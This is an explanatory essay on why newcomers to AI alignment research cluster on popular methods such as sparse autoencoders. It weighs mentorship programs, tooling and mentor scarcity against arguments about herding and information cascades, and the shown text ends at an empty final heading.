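# Why newcomers' alignment projects cluster on popular methods, and whether they should

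## How newcomers enter alignment research, and what a sparse autoencoder is

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Newcomers usually begin with a short research project in a mentorship program, at a hackathon or on their own. They have to choose a topic before they know the field well, and many choose whichever method is popular at the time. In 2024 that method was the sparse autoencoder, a technique for breaking the internal activity of a language model into parts that a person can name.

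People in the field disagree about whether this clustering does harm. Some think beginners learn fastest on a popular method because it has tools, tutorials and people to ask. Others think newcomers are copying one another's choices, which makes their careers succeed or fail together. Still others point to the programs, which choose the mentors and so determine much of what a newcomer can work on.

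### Three ways in

Mentorship programs pair newcomers with senior researchers for a fixed number of weeks. The best documented is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London and pays its fellows. In summer 2024, MATS supported about 90 fellows with 40 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the next year, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, which ought to widen the choice of topics, although the mentors can still favor the same method.

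The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) requires less time. Its mentees work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, and many successful mentees had no research experience when they started. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from more than 80 in fall 2025, when it expected to accept over 200 people. Applications in the fall round were unevenly spread. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project drew 249, and the organizers now urge people to try less competitive ones.

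Smaller programs follow other formats. LASR Labs runs a full-time, 13-week program in London. Teams of three or four each write one paper under a supervisor, according to *LASR Labs applications open* (Riggs and Robertson, 2025). Pivotal Research, also in London, takes about 25 fellows for nine weeks. At AI Safety Camp, online teams spend three months on projects the organizers have already selected.

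Apart Research runs weekend hackathons on AI safety. By November 2025 it had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports across 45 events. It invites the most promising teams into a "Studio" of four to six weeks, where they turn their idea into a research proposal, and then into a fellowship of four to six months, where they turn the proposal into a paper. Apart had supported 105 fellows by the same date, so very few participants reach the fellowship, and Apart describes this narrowing as deliberate. Partner organizations can also commission an event on a subject they choose, and one partnership tried out interpretability tools from the company Goodfire.

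The people at these events are often beginners. *Running the Bogota Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a 2026 hackathon that gave teams 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages and drew 216 submissions. At the Bogotá site, 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research before.

Other newcomers start without an organizer. They work through a tutorial, pick an open question and post what they find, often on the forum LessWrong. The forum's index page for the method, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists resources they could have found by mid-2024, including coding exercises from November 2023, already-trained autoencoders for the small language model GPT-2 from February 2024, and a list of more than 45 project ideas that Apollo Research posted that July. No program enrolls these people, so nobody publishes a cohort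 size for them.

### From application to extension at MATS

MATS closed applications for its Winter 2027 cohort on September 6, 2026, and the program starts on January 19. Applicants first complete a general application, which covers their background, the names of two referees, some written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. They also choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as Theory, Biosecurity, and Policy & Governance. Someone who wants to study the insides of language models would choose Empirical. Applicants to that track who advance take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill; the coding test lasts three to five hours.

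She applies to streams only after that. A stream is one mentor or mentor team with its own research agenda, and according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* she may apply to as many as she likes within her track. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or give them a work test, and rank those they would take. A matching procedure combines their rankings with hers and produces a single offer in November.

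The research phase lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200 and provides housing and $24,000 of computing. Our applicant can expect at least one hour a week with her mentor, and usually a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. *Applying to MATS* says that most fellows settle the scope of their project with their mentor in the early weeks. They hand in a research plan partway through and present a poster at a closing symposium.

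How freely fellows can choose their projects depends on the stream. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign the direction. Fellows in the Anthropic stream hear researchers pitch projects, spend about a week trying some out and then submit preferences. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, subject to his agreement. In most streams, therefore, fellows choose a mentor before they choose a method, and the mentor has already narrowed the range of methods.

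Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, selects people differently. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, only some of whom would go on to the full program. For the rest, the selection process may have been their first alignment project.

After the main phase, a fellow with a strong project and her mentor's endorsement can apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months. MATS reports accepting about 80% of those who apply. In its Autumn 2026 call for applications, MATS says that over 80% of all fellows receive an extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. Both figures can be right only if nearly every fellow applies. Extensions also make the early choice of method more important, since a method that a fellow picks in her first weeks can occupy her for more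 than a year.

### Why area and method need separate counts

A research area is a broad field of work, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, or evaluations, which test what models can do and tend to do. A method is a specific technique within an area. The sparse autoencoder is a method within mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by its internal computations.

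The MATS cohort of summer 2024 illustrates the difference. Its fellows were spread reasonably well across mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, governance and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. But the papers that MATS lists for the cohort include at least three about sparse autoencoders: one proposes a new way to train them, one a new way to measure them and one a new theory of what they should optimize. A count by area would group these with another interpretability paper on the list, which reverse-engineers small networks that compute a mathematical operation and does not mention sparse autoencoders in its summary.

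A cohort can be evenly divided among research areas and still be concentrated on one method. Suppose 100 fellows divide evenly among four areas, and 20 of the 25 in interpretability train sparse autoencoders, while the other 80 fellows are spread across thirty techniques. One bad result for sparse autoencoders would then affect a fifth of the cohort and four-fifths of its interpretability researchers.

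Labels can also mislead in the other direction, because a stream can stay in the same area while its methods change almost completely. Nanda's summer 2026 stream is still listed under interpretability, but the work he describes includes reading and editing a model's written reasoning, which requires no access to the model's internals.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often hundreds or thousands long. Researchers call this list an activation and loosely call each position in it a neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, though researchers would like each one to stand for a single concept.

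The likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. Each neuron then contributes to many features, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on these activations to undo the mixing. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form in three formulas. The encoder comes first:

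h = ReLU(z · W_enc + b_enc)

Here z is the activation, a row of d numbers. W_enc is a grid of learned weights with d rows and m columns, and b_enc is a row of m learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result, h, has m entries, and researchers make m much larger than d. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

ẑ = h · W_dec + b_dec

W_dec has m rows of d numbers each, and together these rows form the dictionary. Each row is one dictionary item, a direction that the network has learned. The entries of h give the amount of each item to add up, b_dec is a last learned offset, and ẑ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

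L = ‖z − ẑ‖₂² + α‖h‖₁

The term ‖z − ẑ‖₂² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of z and ẑ. The sparsity penalty, α‖h‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values in h multiplied by α, a number the researcher sets in advance. It grows with the total strength at which dictionary items are used, which pushes most entries of h to zero. Shu and colleagues point out that without this penalty, the network could reproduce its input perfectly without separating it into distinct features.

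A toy case with made-up numbers shows the effect. Let the activation be z = (3.1, 5.2, 1.5), let the offset b_dec be zero and let the dictionary hold five items:

- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- C = (1, 0, 0)
- D = (0, 1, 0)
- E = (0, 0, 1)

One way to rebuild z is to take 3.1 of C, 5.2 of D and 1.5 of E, which is exact but only restates the three neurons. Another is to take 5 of A and 2 of B, which gives (3.0, 5.2, 1.6) and a reconstruction error of 0.02. With α = 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 0.98 and the two-item version has a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.72, so training favors the two-item version. If the researcher had set α to 0.001, the losses would be about 0.010 and 0.027, and training would favor the exact version. Much of the skill in training an SAE is in balancing accuracy against sparsity.

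The dictionary items have no labels at first. To label one, a researcher collects the passages of text in which it is most active and looks for what they share. Shu and colleagues show an item that is active in a passage about cooking starch and that favors words such as "food" and "product". If the same procedure suggested "legal language" for A and "asking a question" for B, the three opaque numbers in z could be read as a good deal of legal language and some questioning.

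Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers use indirect measures such as reconstruction error and sparsity. There are many ways to improve those measures a little. Shu and colleagues tabulate thirteen variants of the basic design, six that change the architecture and seven that change the training.

### The linear probe as the baseline

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can use a much simpler method, a classifier called a linear probe. To detect harmful intent in users' requests, for example, she collects requests with and without it, records the model's activation z for each, and fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that w · z + b is positive for harmful requests and negative for the rest. With w = (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) and b = −2, the activation from the toy case scores 1.07, so the probe classifies the request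 as harmful.

The probe needs labeled examples and detects one concept, while the SAE needs no labels and may find concepts that nobody thought to look for. When the concept is known in advance, both methods can be used to detect it, and the probe takes far fewer resources. For that reason, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses the probe as the standard baseline.

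Researchers disagree about which area the probe belongs to. In a reply to that post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that a probe that serves only as a classifier should not count as interpretability. Anyone who sorts newcomers' projects by area has to decide whether to count such probes as interpretability, and the totals depend on that decision.

### The method from 2022 to 2026

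In December 2022, researchers at Conjecture posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to take features out of superposition. Interest rose steeply after two papers in autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* in September and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. The LessWrong index lists about a hundred posts from 2024, including the March launch of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, and the early release in July of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. That year researchers also moved from studying small models such as GPT-2 to studying GPT-4 and Claude 3. On March 26, 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were making SAE research a lower priority, after the method had disappointed in practical tests. They added that they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and still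 expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring puzzling model behavior. Work on SAEs continued into 2026, with February posts on matching SAE features between layers and on flaws in cross-layer transcoders, a closely related method. The 2026 posts are far fewer than those from 2024, and most drew little response from readers.

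## The case for starting on the method with the best tools

People who defend clustering think that good tools and people to ask matter more to a beginner than an original topic. Neel Nanda, who makes the case most fully, thinks mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because there is a lot of teaching material and the experiments need little computing power and give results quickly.

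He also built one of the tools, a library called TransformerLens. When he tried independent research after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, he found plenty of good software for training and running models but very little for examining their internals, so he wrote the library to fill that gap. In its documentation, he claims that researchers can solve many important open problems "with a small model in a Colab notebook". Colab runs code on Google's machines through a web browser and is free to start using.

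Quick results matter because, in Nanda's view, beginners should first learn the research skills that give fast feedback. You can tell within minutes or hours whether you wrote and debugged an experiment well. It takes weeks to judge a decision about which experiment to run next or when to give up on a direction, and months to judge an idea. He advises beginners to rely on others for the slower skills at first, by extending a published paper or taking a question from a mentor. A newcomer who spends her first month looking for an original topic is practicing the skill with the slowest feedback. If she picks a popular method, other people have already done much of the choosing for her.

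The schedule he suggested in September 2025 follows from this. A beginner spends at most a month, about 200 working hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that she works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops each project at the end of the sprint unless it is going very well.

However, Nanda told beginners not to worry about fads during the throwaway projects, but to start avoiding them when they move on to longer ones. He described incremental work on SAEs, including papers he had been involved in, as a fad that was nearly over. His advice therefore supports spending a few weeks on a crowded method, but gives much less support to spending a 12-week program on one and none to the extension that often follows.

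### What work each tool removes

The usual software for running a language model returns the model's output. A researcher who wants the activations in between has to write code for that particular model's structure. TransformerLens, released in 2022, removes this step. Two lines of Python load GPT-2 and save its activations for a piece of text. The researcher can also edit, delete or replace an activation while the model runs to test whether it causes a behavior or merely accompanies it.

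Until recently, the maintainers of TransformerLens had to rewrite each new family of models inside the library, so it lagged behind the models people wanted to study. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a design that wraps the original model instead. Version 2 supported roughly two dozen families, and version 3, released on April 17, 2026, supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. At release it still lacked the old options for splitting a model across several processors, which matters more for large models than for the small ones beginners use.

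With Callum McDougall's ARENA tutorials, a beginner doesn't have to design her own course. The tutorials are coding exercises with solutions, written in TransformerLens. Students build GPT-2 from scratch and reproduce a well-known analysis of how the model predicts which name comes next in a sentence. The maintainers of TransformerLens still recommended the tutorials to beginners in 2026. Nanda considers only a few of the chapters essential. For SAEs, he tells beginners to skim or skip the first part, because they need to know how to use a trained SAE but don't need to train one.

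They can skip the training by using SAELens, a library that Joseph Bloom and colleagues released in 2024 and that has since reached version 6. A few lines of code download a trained dictionary. The example in its documentation uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the encoder formula, d is 2,304 and m is about 16,000 for this dictionary.

Training such a dictionary from scratch is a much bigger job. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives 200,000 training steps as a reasonable default, with 2,048 or 4,096 activations at each step. That comes to 410 to 820 million activations from a single layer. For a model as wide as Gemma 2 2B, storing them at two bytes per number would take roughly 2 to 4 terabytes. Anthropic's researchers also try several values of the sparsity penalty and keep the one that gives the most useful features, so one good dictionary can take several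 runs.

Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, on July 31, 2024, so other researchers can use these instead of training their own. The team hoped that outside researchers would use it on problems that appear only in larger models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor released in December 2025, with dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A beginner could not have made these dictionaries. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make them, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

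The website Neuronpedia removes the remaining work of finding out what the dictionary items mean. It began as a game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. In early 2024, Neuronpedia dropped the game to focus on helping researchers, and announced that a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund would let one developer work on it full-time. A visitor can now look up a feature, read the passages that activate it most and turn it up to see how the model's output changes. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* advertises all this with "no setup and no GPU", the processor researchers normally need to run these models.

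Free hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a similar interface for one of Meta's models, and the company withdrew the interface in February 2026.

Good tools are also a poor guide to which method is most promising, because they take years to build and stay available after the experts have changed their minds. Gemma Scope 2 came out about nine months after the Google DeepMind team had made SAE research a lower priority, as the team acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. A beginner who compared tools in 2026 would have found better tools for SAEs than in 2024, when interest in SAEs was at its height.

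### Twelve hours with the tools and without them

Nanda's application task shows how far a beginner can get. For the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. General study beforehand did not count toward the limit, so the task measures what someone can do once they know the basics.

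Suppose an applicant wants to know how Gemma 2 2B recognizes harmful requests. The hours below are made up for illustration.

- **Hours 1 and 2.** She types a few harmful requests into Neuronpedia, sees which dictionary items are active and reads the passages that activate them most.
- **Hour 3.** She opens a Colab notebook and loads the model and the SAE for layer 12.
- **Hours 4 to 6.** She collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, records the activations for each and ranks the 16,000 items by how much more active they are on the harmful ones.
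- **Hours 7 to 9.** She switches off the top item while the model runs and checks whether it refuses less often.
- **Hours 10 and 11.** She fits a linear probe to the same activations and compares it with the top item on requests that neither has seen.
- **Hour 12.** She reads a random sample of the requests that each one got wrong.

The probe may well do better, but the project would still make a good application, because Nanda prefers a careful negative result to a weak positive one. He also warned applicants that it is easy to waste effort on SAEs when a simpler method would do.

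The computing costs almost nothing. The model's weights take up about 5 gigabytes and the SAE's roughly 74 million weights another 0.3, so both fit on one modest GPU. The main expense Nanda recommends is a $20-a-month language model subscription to help with reading and code. Later projects cost more, since he tells people to learn to rent GPUs once they outgrow Colab. For comparison, MATS budgets up to $16,000 of computing a month for each fellow on a technical track in its Winter 2027 program, and up to $8,000 on the other tracks.

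Suppose she had chosen scalable oversight and wanted to know whether a weak model can catch a stronger model's coding errors when a third model writes critiques. She would need a set of programs with known errors that the weak model usually misses on its own. Then she would have to write instructions for each model, decide how to score the answers and add a condition without critiques. She might get her first result in the tenth hour. If the weak model caught 60% of the errors, she would have trouble judging whether that was good, because she would have no standard baseline.

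This comparison probably overstates the advantage today. The oversight project needs no access to a model's internals, so she could run it through a paid API without a GPU. Language models can also write much of the code she lacks. Nanda attributes a good part of the recent improvement in his fellows to better language models. He often recommends beginning an investigation by talking to the model, and one project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in advanced models, needed nothing more elaborate. The tools gave SAEs a large head start in 2024, but by 2026 a newcomer with a good coding assistant could start almost as quickly in several other areas.

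### One mentor, many similar projects

Clustering may also make better use of mentors, who are scarcer than applicants. In Nanda's winter 2026 round, about eight fellows were to work in four pairs, and he planned to meet each pair for an hour and a half a week. That is 72 hours over 12 weeks for four papers. The summer 2026 research phase also has about eight places, according to DMANET. Across MATS, the average mentor has only slightly more than one fellow.

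Nanda explains that so little time can be enough because good judgment about research is quick to apply, even though it takes a long time to acquire. A mentor can say in a few minutes that an experiment lacks a baseline or that a direction has stopped producing anything. If the fellows work on similar problems, the mentor can give several of them the same warning and has only one body of literature to follow. With eight unrelated topics, he would have to prepare separately for each or give worse advice.

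Beginners working on similar projects can also help one another. In the online phase, Nanda has too many candidates to supervise them all closely. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then work in pairs on a two-week, full-time research sprint. He reports that the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five people he did not select found other MATS mentors through the phase, and he helped eight to ten others turn their sprints into papers. These are Nanda's own figures about a program he runs, and they don't separate the benefit of the shared subject from the benefit of working with him or the other participants.

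His example also supports sharing an area more than sharing a method. His stream has stayed in the same area while its methods have changed, so a mentor seems able to supervise eight people without having all eight train SAEs.

### Results that others can check

People who use the same method can compare their results. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries from OpenAI, Fudan University, EleutherAI, Goodfire and others, and a newcomer with a new design can measure it against theirs. A shared method also makes it easier to find out that the method is weak. The site includes SAEs from a Stanford group whose project found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering a model's output. If each group had used a private technique, a result like that would have applied only to one group's work.

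Using the same method is not enough to make beginners' results comparable. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that when they trained an SAE for twice as long with half as many dictionary items, its reconstruction error and sparsity penalty changed by less than 1%, but the number of items active at once fell by 30%. Two beginners could therefore publish quite different sparsity figures for dictionaries that are about equally good. Anthropic also warned that total losses are not comparable when researchers set the sparsity penalty differently. Beginners avoid both problems by downloading the same trained dictionary, which is a better argument for Gemma Scope than for SAE projects in general.

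Shared software creates its own risks. Earlier versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights when loading it, but version 3 does so only if the user asks, so two people who follow the same tutorial with different versions can get different numbers. Larson also notes that when the maintainers rewrote each model inside the library, any difference from the original could introduce a bug. Everyone who used that model would then have had the same bug, and comparing their results would not have revealed it.

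### What research teams said they needed

Clustering would make more sense if research teams mainly wanted people who can carry out experiments in an established field. MATS staff looked into this in the winter and spring of 2024 through 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into "connectors", who develop new ideas and link theory to experiment; "iterators", who run many experiments well and learn from each one; and "amplifiers", who manage people and projects.

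Most of the demand was for iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them. Organizations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted iterators, because each usually pursued its founder's ideas and had little use for a second visionary. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted managers first and iterators second. Even funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few promising directions to many speculative new agendas. MATS concluded that it should select more iterators, who are also easier to identify and train.

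A newcomer who joins a crowded method is training to be an iterator, so the interviews partly support her choice. But they took place when SAEs were most popular, and they covered existing organizations, which want help with their existing plans. The interviewees also disagreed about what the field would need later. If language models now do more of the routine coding, as Nanda's experience suggests, teams may need fewer people for the work that iterators did in 2024.

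One reader of the interview report objected that a field gains less from each person it adds to the same direction, and gave the example of 100 people already working on interpretability. A co-author, yams, replied that the interviewees worked on many different agendas, each of which could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if it had enough managers and money. But yams agreed that more of the same talent brings diminishing returns, and said that five iterators, one manager and one connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 iterators. This supports varied teams and weakens the case for sending every beginner to the same method.

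Mechanistic interpretability, the most popular area, also had few jobs. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that the area had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide, 17 of them on Anthropic's own team. In response to the MATS report, a member of that team said managers were its most important hire at the time. A shortage of managers is a reason to give each one several similar projects, but it also limits how many iterators the field can employ.

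### The reply that skills carry over

Critics object that ease draws newcomers to problems they can solve rather than those that matter most. The usual reply is that the topic of a first project hardly matters, because the skills carry over. Nanda's list of quick skills supports this, since writing an experiment, finding a subtle bug and judging whether a result supports a claim are useful with any method. In the SAE example above, the applicant also fits a probe, builds a dataset and runs a causal test, and she would still need all three skills if researchers stopped using SAEs.

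Other things she learns are of little use outside SAE research, such as how to choose a sparsity penalty, how to recognize a dictionary item that never activates, and what the thirteen variants of the basic design are. She will probably be able to reuse most of what she learns if she uses a trained SAE as one tool among several, and less if she spends a year improving the training procedure.

The reply is an empirical claim, and the people who make it mostly rely on their own experience as mentors. Some of that experience supports the claim. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little interpretability before, and he reports that they did very well, which suggests that ability from other fields transfers quickly. But he had chosen those eight after a 12-hour task and a five-week trial, so they were unusually good at learning a new field. He also tells experienced researchers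 from other fields to expect to relearn some of their instincts in interpretability, and people who leave interpretability may have to do the same. Testing the claim would require following newcomers who started on SAEs and comparing how quickly they took up later methods with people of similar ability who had started elsewhere.

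## The case that newcomers are herding

Critics of clustering mostly accept that beginners learn faster on a popular method. They object that the easy problems may not be the important ones, and that if a whole cohort works on one method, its failure sets everyone back. Only some clustering is herding in the strict sense, where a newcomer picks a method because others picked it and gives less weight to what she knows herself. A crowd can also form because many people independently notice that the same method is the easiest. People may even join a crowd despite their doubts, because a shared mistake does less harm to their reputations.

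### Why researchers drift toward easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people in the field choose work because it is easy. He compares them to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

Part of Wentworth's explanation is selection. Two graduates might each get a few months of funding. One works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She learns how hard the problem is, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks the second graduate has done nothing about any likely obstacle to safe AI. But funders can tell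 whether someone is producing results much more easily than whether the results matter. After some years, most of the people still in the field work on easy problems, even if they had no preference for them at the start.

Wentworth also thinks newcomers drift toward easier problems before anyone has judged them. A newcomer studying latent knowledge may notice that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier. She finds her reasons afterward, and if someone argues her out of one, she finds another. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who he says do see ways to begin, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

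Readers disputed several parts of Wentworth's argument. One replied that a few months without progress is poor evidence that a problem is hopeless. Another pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and that researchers have probably lost as much time by persisting with failed theoretical agendas as by choosing easy problems. Wentworth blamed recruitment from student clubs, but a member of the MATS team answered that only about 20% of its recent fellows were undergraduates. The claim about flinching is the weakest part, since Wentworth admits he is speculating about what other people are thinking.

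Wentworth is also less critical of interpretability than his streetlight comparison suggests. When another researcher defended it, Wentworth agreed that interpretability might plausibly reach the core problems, given about ten times as much time as he expects the field to have. He still considered most interpretability work poor. His argument is therefore a stronger case against a newcomer spending a year improving a sparsity penalty than against a newcomer choosing interpretability.

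### Interpretability in 2023

Charbel-Raphaël, who taught AI safety courses in France, attacked interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He thought that, for almost any safety goal, some method that doesn't involve looking inside the model would work better. Many people went into interpretability hoping to detect deception, which he considered out of reach. He also objected to the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones, which is close to what many people later hoped to do with sparse autoencoders. He pointed out that a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognize a gun.

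He then turned to beginners. At the end of the June 2023 ARENA course, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. Apart's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other events. Interpretability streams at MATS were among the hardest to get into, and he worried that rejected applicants became discouraged. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* he also admits that he sent too many students into the area. He had once chosen it almost entirely because he had a background in mathematics and machine learning and wanted to use it.

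These figures show that newcomers cluster, but not why. The organizer of that ARENA round replied that the final projects were there to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants chose interpretability largely because they had spent so much time around people working on it. He meant this as a defense, but it also describes how copying starts. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Charbel-Raphaël about the value of interpretability, calling it the clearest bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. But he thought the figures showed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight.

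In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël was more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he withdrew his claim that publishing such research was too dangerous. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He also still wanted junior researchers to be spread more widely and was pleased that ARENA and MATS had broadened what they offered. His evidence for changing his view dates from 2024, before the Google DeepMind team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders.

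About a third of the final projects in MATS's summer 2023 cohort involved evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A reader of the program's retrospective suspected MATS of favoring projects with clear feedback and easily shown results over more speculative and neglected work. Asked what mix would be better, the reader suggested perhaps half those shares or less.

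MATS replied that projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value for reducing catastrophic risk. It supported speculative work mainly as a hedge and for what it might uncover. Its examples of speculative work from the same cohort included agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealized agents) and activation engineering (steering a model by editing its activations). MATS also said that its funders' preferences partly determined its choice of mentors, and that it had turned down only about two prospective mentors. If so, the neglected subjects were short of mentors before any newcomer made a choice.

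### How copying can mislead careful people

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post about the field's priorities, says in a footnote that people imitate those who are visibly doing well. It adds that in alignment, the people with money, confidence and a growing number of colleagues mostly work on interpretability or on making models follow instructions.

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people who reason correctly can still copy one another into a mistake. Suppose one of two methods, A and B, is better, but nobody knows which. Each newcomer has a private opinion, perhaps from reading or a trial project, with a 60% chance of being right. The newcomers choose one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not why. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own opinion.

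The first newcomer follows her own opinion. If the second agrees with her, he makes the same choice. If he disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own opinion. Either way, his choice reveals his opinion. Now suppose both chose A, and the third newcomer favors B. If each opinion is right 60% of the time, each changes the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Two opinions for A and one for B give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5, or 1.5 to 1 in favor of A, so she rightly chooses A against her own opinion.

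But she would have chosen A whatever she thought, so the fourth newcomer learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, defines a cascade as a situation in which the best choice no longer depends on a person's private information. Opposite choices cancel out, so only one method's lead over the other matters. With these numbers, a cascade starts as soon as one method leads by two.

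The chance that the crowd settles on the worse method follows from the first two choices:

- Both are right: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- Both are wrong: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- They differ: 0.48, and the next two people start again from nothing

A split only restarts the process, so the crowd ends on the worse method with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. Someone choosing alone picks the worse method 40% of the time. Copying therefore helps almost every newcomer, and telling one of them to stop would be bad advice.

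Copying can hurt the group as a whole. If 100 newcomers choose independently, about 40 of them pick the worse method in a typical cohort, and the other 60 can carry on if it fails. If they copy, the average number who pick the worse method falls to about 31, but nearly everyone picks the better method in about two cohorts out of three and the worse one in the rest. The chance that a cascade has started is 52% after two people, 77% after four and over 97% after ten.

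Most of what the newcomers know is then lost. If 101 of them wrote down their opinions and all went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A crowd in a cascade, however large, is about as reliable as a vote among five people. *Social Learning with Questions* (2018) reports a way around this from earlier research. If a few people choose without seeing what others did, their choices reveal their opinions, and later people can learn from them. The chance that a person chooses this way can fall in inverse proportion to her place in line. If the tenth person had a one in ten chance and the hundredth a one in a hundred chance, about five of the first 100 would do so. Each would help the people after her, but she would be right 60% of the time, when copying would have made her right 69% of the time.

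In the comments on Wentworth's post, a physics doctoral student asked how to start in alignment. One commenter advised thinking about the problem from scratch and keeping the existing field at a distance at first. Another recommended MATS, even if the project was of doubtful use, as a good place to learn the field and argue with people about it. A critic replied that the program would surround the student with people pushing them toward the usual work, and that the pressure would continue afterward.

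### Where the cascade model fits badly

Alignment newcomers differ from the people in the model in ways that make copying both less and more dangerous.

Newcomers can see reasons as well as choices. Researchers post their arguments, failed experiments and warnings on public forums, and Nanda has warned beginners about fads. Newcomers also learn how earlier choices turned out, which nobody in the model does. Even a little public information can break a cascade. If a respected team publishes a result against A that is no more reliable than one private opinion, A's lead falls from two to one, and the next newcomer who favors B will choose B.

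The model also assumes that the opinions are independent. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a single community held together by shared web forums, career advice and prize competitions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a tight circle of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, funds many of the training programs, including MATS and ARENA. Two early newcomers may therefore make the same choice because they read the same opinion. If the second newcomer took her opinion from the first one's source half the time, the crowd would be wrong about 37% of the time. If she always did, it would be wrong 40% of the time. Copying would then be no more accurate than choosing alone, and whenever the crowd was wrong, everyone would make the same mistake.

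In the herding model, a method is worth the same however many people choose it. In alignment, each extra person on a crowded method probably adds less, so the field would do best if some people chose the weaker method.

Finally, newcomers choose in a less strict order than the model assumes. Members of a cohort choose at about the same time, mostly from what mentors offer, and they can switch later. The 31% therefore doesn't estimate how often alignment newcomers are wrong. The model does show that a crowd's size is weak evidence about a method, since 200 people may be following the opinions of two.

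### Being wrong in company

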